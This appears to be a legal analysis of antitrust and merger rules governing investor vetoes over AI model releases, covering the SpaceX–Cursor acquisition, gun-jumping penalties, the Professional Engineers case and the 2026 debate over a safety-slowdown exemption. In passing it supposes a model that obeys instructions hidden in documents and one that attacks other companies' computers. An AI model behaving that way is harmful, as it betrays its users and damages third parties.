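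Once SpaceX exercised the option, it could no longer argue that it might not buy Cursor. The engineers' work may have stayed the same, but they were now working with a company that SpaceX had chosen to acquire. The exercise would also matter in the EU, if the deal was large enough there for EU review, because an option does not normally give control unless binding agreements will lead to its exercise soon.

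The published consent rights took effect at signing on 16 June, so they are not evidence that SpaceX controlled Cursor's spending or hiring in April or May, though the option agreement may have contained its own restrictions. From June, an authority could examine these rights together with the joint training, the shared offices and SpaceX's role as compute supplier. Dealings that were harmless between a supplier and its customer could raise competition concerns once SpaceX could also refuse consent to Cursor's contracts with other suppliers.

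The agreement required the companies to file under the HSR Act within 20 business days, or by about the middle of July. Filings and their dates are usually confidential. If the companies filed in June, the waiting period could have ended before Grok 4.5 came out. If they filed at the deadline, it probably had not. The release date therefore does not prove that the launch came before US clearance, although much of the joint training clearly did. In either case, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applied until the merger closed.

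The possible HSR penalty is small beside the deal. From the option to the closing was 117 days, and from the signing to the closing was 59. At $53,088 a day, the maximum for each company would be

117 × $53,088 = $6,211,296

if a violation began with the option, or about $3.1 million if it began at signing. Both figures are too high, because a violation would have ended with the waiting period, at some point before the closing. SpaceX now owns Cursor and would in effect pay both penalties. Even the higher figure, doubled, is about 0.02% of the $60 billion price.

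### Did any authority investigate?

No authority has announced a gun-jumping inquiry into SpaceX and Cursor. The press reports of Burnham's guidelines describe a company trying to avoid one and mention no request from the FTC or the Justice Department. The agencies often investigate in private, so the lack of an announcement is only moderate evidence that they saw no problem.

The merger's clearance does not settle whether the companies jumped the gun either. Brazil's technical office approved the purchase in July, and the US waiting period must have ended before the companies could lawfully close in August. Those reviews concerned whether the merger would harm competition, whereas a gun-jumping case would concern who ran Cursor before the merger closed. In both the XCL and Duke cases, the government let the purchase go ahead and penalised the companies for gun-jumping years later.

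## Does a safety purpose change the analysis?

A competing investor that blocks an AI developer's model cannot defend the veto under US antitrust law by arguing that less competition makes the public safer. It may be able to defend a narrow safety condition that a lawful partnership reasonably needs. Under the HSR Act, a buyer that takes control of a developer before the waiting period ends breaks the law whatever its reasons.

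### Professional Engineers

The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's members included consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges and factories. Its code of ethics forbade members to quote a price until a client had chosen an engineer, and required them to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices first. The government sued in 1972 under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

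The Society argued that price competition was dangerous because an engineer who won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to do inferior work. The trial court ruled against the Society without deciding whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that the answer did not matter. Under the rule of reason, judges consider only how a restraint affects competition. The Society's argument depended on the ban keeping fees up, so it confirmed the harm to competition instead of justifying it.

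The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, and the Court thought exempting every such product would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that considers itself unsuited to competition can ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers successfully did.

This reasoning is least convincing when the people at risk are not the customers. The Court assumed that competition improves safety because buyers can choose between offers. A business will pay for an AI model that doesn't leak its files, but it has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that commercial pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety, and that fear of antitrust may deter joint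 testing that would help. The Court left little room for this argument in a lawsuit. It held that judges may not ask whether competition is good or bad, even if competition sometimes has bad results.

A developer is still free to hold back a model for as long as it likes, provided it makes that decision on its own. The Court said that an engineer could decline to discuss prices until the client's needs were clear, as long as the decision was the engineer's own. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports that Meta delayed its Muse AI agent to strengthen its security, without asking other companies to do the same. The antitrust problem begins when a competitor has a contractual right to make the developer wait.

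### Ancillary restraints

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that supports a lawful deal and is reasonably necessary to it. The Supreme Court traced the idea to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, a 1711 English case in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise had a time limit and covered only the area where the bakery had operated. The public temporarily lost a possible competitor, but such promises made bakeries easier to sell, which gave people a reason to build them up.

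An agreement between rivals that only limits output does not support such a deal. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that these "naked" restraints are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects. The firm adds that a safety justification is unlikely to make them lawful.

Safety can justify some restraints on how a product reaches the market. In a footnote in *Professional Engineers*, the Court noted that courts had upheld such restraints when they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public from harm or the seller from liability. One example was *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), in which a maker of hair products had stopped a distributor from selling its professional products to the public.

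Unlike the engineers' code, which bound a whole profession, an investor's veto binds one developer. If the veto is part of a real investment or partnership, a court would probably examine its effects before condemning it. Those effects would be much larger if the developer were one of three leading companies than if it were one of thirty. The rule about acceptable justifications would still apply, so the investor could not argue that customers are better off with fewer capable models. It could argue that testing makes the model a better product, or that it would not have hosted the model without some protection.

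The investor would then have to explain why it needed this particular veto. A cloud provider can easily justify refusing to host a model that fails its security test, but it would struggle to justify stopping the developer from selling that model elsewhere, since the provider's own customers would never use it. If venture funds invested on the same day without a veto, that would also suggest the investment did not depend on one. The provider could answer that it has more to lose than a fund, because the public associates the model with its brand. A right to withdraw its name and stop hosting the model would address much of that concern.

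No court is known to have applied these rules to a veto over an AI model's release. The nearest ruling on an investor's hold over a developer came in September 2026, in a suit by ChatGPT users who said Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the users' claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Because the dispute was about cloud computing, the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat a safety veto.

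### Merger law has no safety exception

Under the HSR Act, the issue is who makes the target's decisions. Suppose a buyer learns during the waiting period that a developer's next model can help design a pathogen, and orders the developer not to release it. Even if the order is wise, the buyer has made one of the developer's most important decisions. The buyer's good motive might persuade the agencies not to sue or to accept a smaller penalty.

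The European rules on control also depend on what an investor can do, so the earlier comparison of four release clauses gave little weight to a safety purpose and a lot to who ran the test. The EU applies Article 101, its ban on anticompetitive agreements, to agreements that fall outside merger law. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the competition lawyer Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination meant to limit output or protect established companies. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common standards may be lawful if they don't keep competitors from entering the market or growing. An investor's veto over a competing model would be hard to fit within that description, because it lets the investor block a competitor's product.

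### Who should be able to stop a release?

The same refusal raises different competition concerns depending on who makes it.

| Who can stop the release | Does it gain from delay? | Main competition concern |
|---|---|---|
| Competing investor | Often, if customers turn to its own model | It may block a safe model to protect its sales |
| Supplier enforcing published use terms | Usually not, since it loses fees | It may enforce the terms selectively, above all if it sells competing models |
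| Independent evaluator | No, if no competitor pays or appoints it | Rival developers may agree among themselves to obey it |
| Government | Not commercially | Large companies may lobby for rules that keep out new ones |

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that both a competing investor and an independent evaluator would stop all 10. The evaluator also stops 9 safe models by mistake. The investor stops 27 safe ones, some by mistake and some because they threaten its sales. About 53% of the models the evaluator stops (10 of 19) are dangerous, compared with 27% of those the investor stops (10 of 37). Both protect the public equally, but the investor deprives it of 18 more safe models. The comparison could change if the investor's engineers, who build similar models themselves, noticed dangers that the evaluator missed.

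A supplier that publishes its terms tells developers in advance what it will not support. If it applies those terms to every customer, a developer has less reason to suspect that a refusal is really about competition, and the developer can take its business elsewhere. Musk's claimed right to take back SpaceX's computers if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity lacks these safeguards. No published contract defines the harm, and SpaceX sells a competing model.

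An independent evaluator has no product to protect. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lasting access like an employee's, comparing the arrangement to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. Holland & Knight point out that this needs no coordination between competitors. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents, but would not approve releases. A developer acting alone could give its evaluator a veto over releases without raising much antitrust concern. If five developers agreed to accept the same evaluator's veto, section 1 of the Sherman Act could apply to their agreement even though the evaluator sells nothing.

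Section 1 does not apply when a government forbids a release by law, because the government is not making an agreement with a competitor. Companies may also ask for such a law. In *Professional Engineers*, the government accepted that the Society could keep trying to influence official policy. But private companies may not impose a policy themselves just because the government has adopted it. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society preferred, and the Court held that this gave the Society no right to impose the method on every other client. Likewise, an investor could not justify a private veto by pointing out that the government tests the models it buys.

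### Narrower vetoes and their cost in safety

An investor that wants a safety check can make it easier to defend by giving up some discretion, usually at some cost to safety.

An objective trigger specifies the test and the result that stops a release, so the investor can't invent an objection just before a launch. Amodei's proposal included "capability checkpoints" of this sort. For example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate would need further safety checks before release.

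Test scores vary by chance. Suppose a score of 20% on 100 hacking tasks triggers extra checks, and a model's true success rate is 22%. The model would score below 20% roughly one time in four and would not trigger the checks. With 1,000 tasks, the chance falls to about 6%. More tasks would not reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for. A general power to stop anything alarming would cover such a danger, but it is also the power a competing investor could most easily abuse.

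The companies could instead let an independent evaluator with no competing product rule on the investor's objections. The investor could still submit evidence. This process takes time, and the evaluator may understand the model less well than the engineers who host it. An evaluator that depends on the developer for future work may also hesitate to rule against it. The companies could reduce that problem by paying a fixed fee whatever the result and jointly choosing the evaluator from a list they agree on when they sign.

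A time limit keeps an investor's objection from delaying a release indefinitely, and the developer knows how long it has to wait. An investor might be able to hold each model once, for 14 days, after which the developer could release it unless the independent decision-maker extended the hold. For a developer that releases a model every three months, 14 days is still about 15% of the time between releases. The developer could also release a model with a serious problem if investigating it takes a month and the decision-maker is slow to extend the hold.

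Antitrust law is most likely to accept a veto that covers only the investor's own products, because the developer can still sell the model elsewhere. How well such a veto protects people depends on the danger. If a model obeys instructions hidden in documents, keeping it out of the investor's office software protects that software's users. But the veto does very little to stop someone from using a model to help make a biological weapon, because that person can get the model from another seller.

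The most useful emergency exception during merger review frees the developer from the buyer's consent rights. SpaceX had five business days to answer Cursor's requests for consent. A developer whose model is attacking other companies' computers can't wait that long to hire a security firm. It should be able to withdraw the model, pay for help and warn users immediately, and tell the buyer afterwards. Because this exception reduces the buyer's control, it should not create a gun-jumping problem.

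A clause that lets the buyer order an emergency shutdown gives it control over the developer's decision before the deal closes, and the HSR Act makes no exception for emergencies. The buyer could warn the developer or the government, but it could not lawfully use the merger agreement to overrule the developer, even if the developer ignored a correct warning. In the EU, the Merger Regulation lets the Commission lift the standstill obligation on request, so a buyer could ask it to do so for a specific safety measure. A request may take too long if the model is already causing harm.

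### An investor that wants an earlier release

An investor can also endanger the public by pressing a developer to release a model too soon. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the AI industry to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. An investor may also be less cautious than the developer. Microsoft, for example, reportedly tested GPT-4 in India against OpenAI's advice.

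Suppose a developer could earn an extra $600 million by launching three months early, but with a 4% chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion. The expected loss from an accident is $800 million, so launching early would leave the developer $200 million worse off on average. An investor with a 15% stake would bear $30 million of that. If the investor also earned $100 million from hosting the model during those three months, it would gain $70 million on average. It would lose money on average only if it owned more than half of the developer. These figures exclude the harm an accident would do to other people.

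Section 1 of the Sherman Act is of little use against an investor that pushes for an early launch, because launching earlier gives customers more choice, at least at first. Merger law covers pressure to launch as well as pressure to delay. In the EU, a right to order a launch can give an investor decisive influence, as can a right to forbid one. In the US, a buyer that set an early launch date during the waiting period would be making a decision that belongs to the target, much as if it had ordered a delay.

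An investor with no right to order a launch can still press for one by making its next payment depend on it. A developer can protect itself with a clause that lets it postpone a launch after a failed safety test without losing the payment or breaking a promise to its distributor. The investor will worry that the developer could use a failed test to excuse an engineering delay, so the companies would again need a clear test and an independent party to confirm the result.

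### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of more capable models together, and officials had to take a position on safety justifications. He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to put an exemption into law. By October the request had apparently grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

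The administration's response was sceptical. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust head, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, and said that any leading AI company with a concern would get a meeting, Mondaq reports. The department was also considering new guidance.

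AI companies did not agree that they needed a waiver either. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it.

European officials were divided over the slowdown. *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported it on 16 September. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the EU's competition chief said the next day that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, which is closer to the Supreme Court's position in 1978. Europe also has nobody who could grant a waiver like the one Amodei wanted, as *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes.

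These officials were discussing cooperation between rivals, not an investor's contract. But US officials are more comfortable with sharing threat information than with agreements on release timing, which could limit output, according to Mondaq. A competing investor's veto gives it power over release timing, even if both companies sincerely adopted the veto for safety. Agency guidance would also only partly protect the veto, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

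On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent subscribers nationwide. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the claims against it to arbitration, but the judge refused to let it separate, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

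No court is known to have ruled on whether the companies broke the law. The plaintiffs rely largely on Amodei's essay and the other chief executives' public replies that day, so they may have trouble proving that the companies agreed to anything. Someone challenging an investor's veto would not have that difficulty, because the agreement would be in the contract.
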